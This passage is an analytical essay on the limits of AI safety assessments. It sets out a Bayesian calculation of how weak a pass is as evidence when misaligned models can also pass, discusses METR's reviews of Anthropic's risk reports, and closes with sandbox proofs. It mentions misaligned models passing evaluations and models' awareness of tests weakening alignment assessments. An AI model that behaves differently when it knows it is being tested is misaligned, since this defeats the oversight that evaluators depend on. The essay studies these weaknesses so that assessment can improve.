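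Doubt about whether the methods would detect a higher risk is particularly damaging, because a test that dangerous models also pass is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, that every well-aligned model passes the assessment and that a share $b$ of misaligned ones pass too. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is

$$\frac{0.1\,b}{0.1\,b + 0.9}.$$

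Passing lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to 1.1% if only a tenth of misaligned models pass, but only to 8.2% if 80% of them do.

An argument from limited capabilities also becomes outdated as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The agreement about July's models is therefore weak evidence about the next ones.

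Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the reasoning but not check the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact the text, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had more access in November but could publish less of what it found. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the accompanying assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had been made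 and describe the important ones in general terms. Outside readers still have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, because they can't recheck it on a computer as they could a Lean proof.

Earlier reviews show why a reviewer should judge the argument separately from its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, indicated that the model could not do the research. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) was also concerned that models' awareness of tests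 weakens alignment assessments.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's eight claims are structured but not standardised, so the criticism applies to them only in part. It is also unclear which observation would refute a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". A developer could improve on this by stating in advance which test results would make it withdraw a claim.

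Some parts of such a case could rest on proof. Anthropic relies partly on sandboxes, which isolate running code, and on security measures that protect the model's weights. Both consist largely of ordinary software. A proof that code inside a sandbox can't open a network connection would hold regardless of the model's goals, as long as engineers installed and configured the sandbox as the proof assumes.
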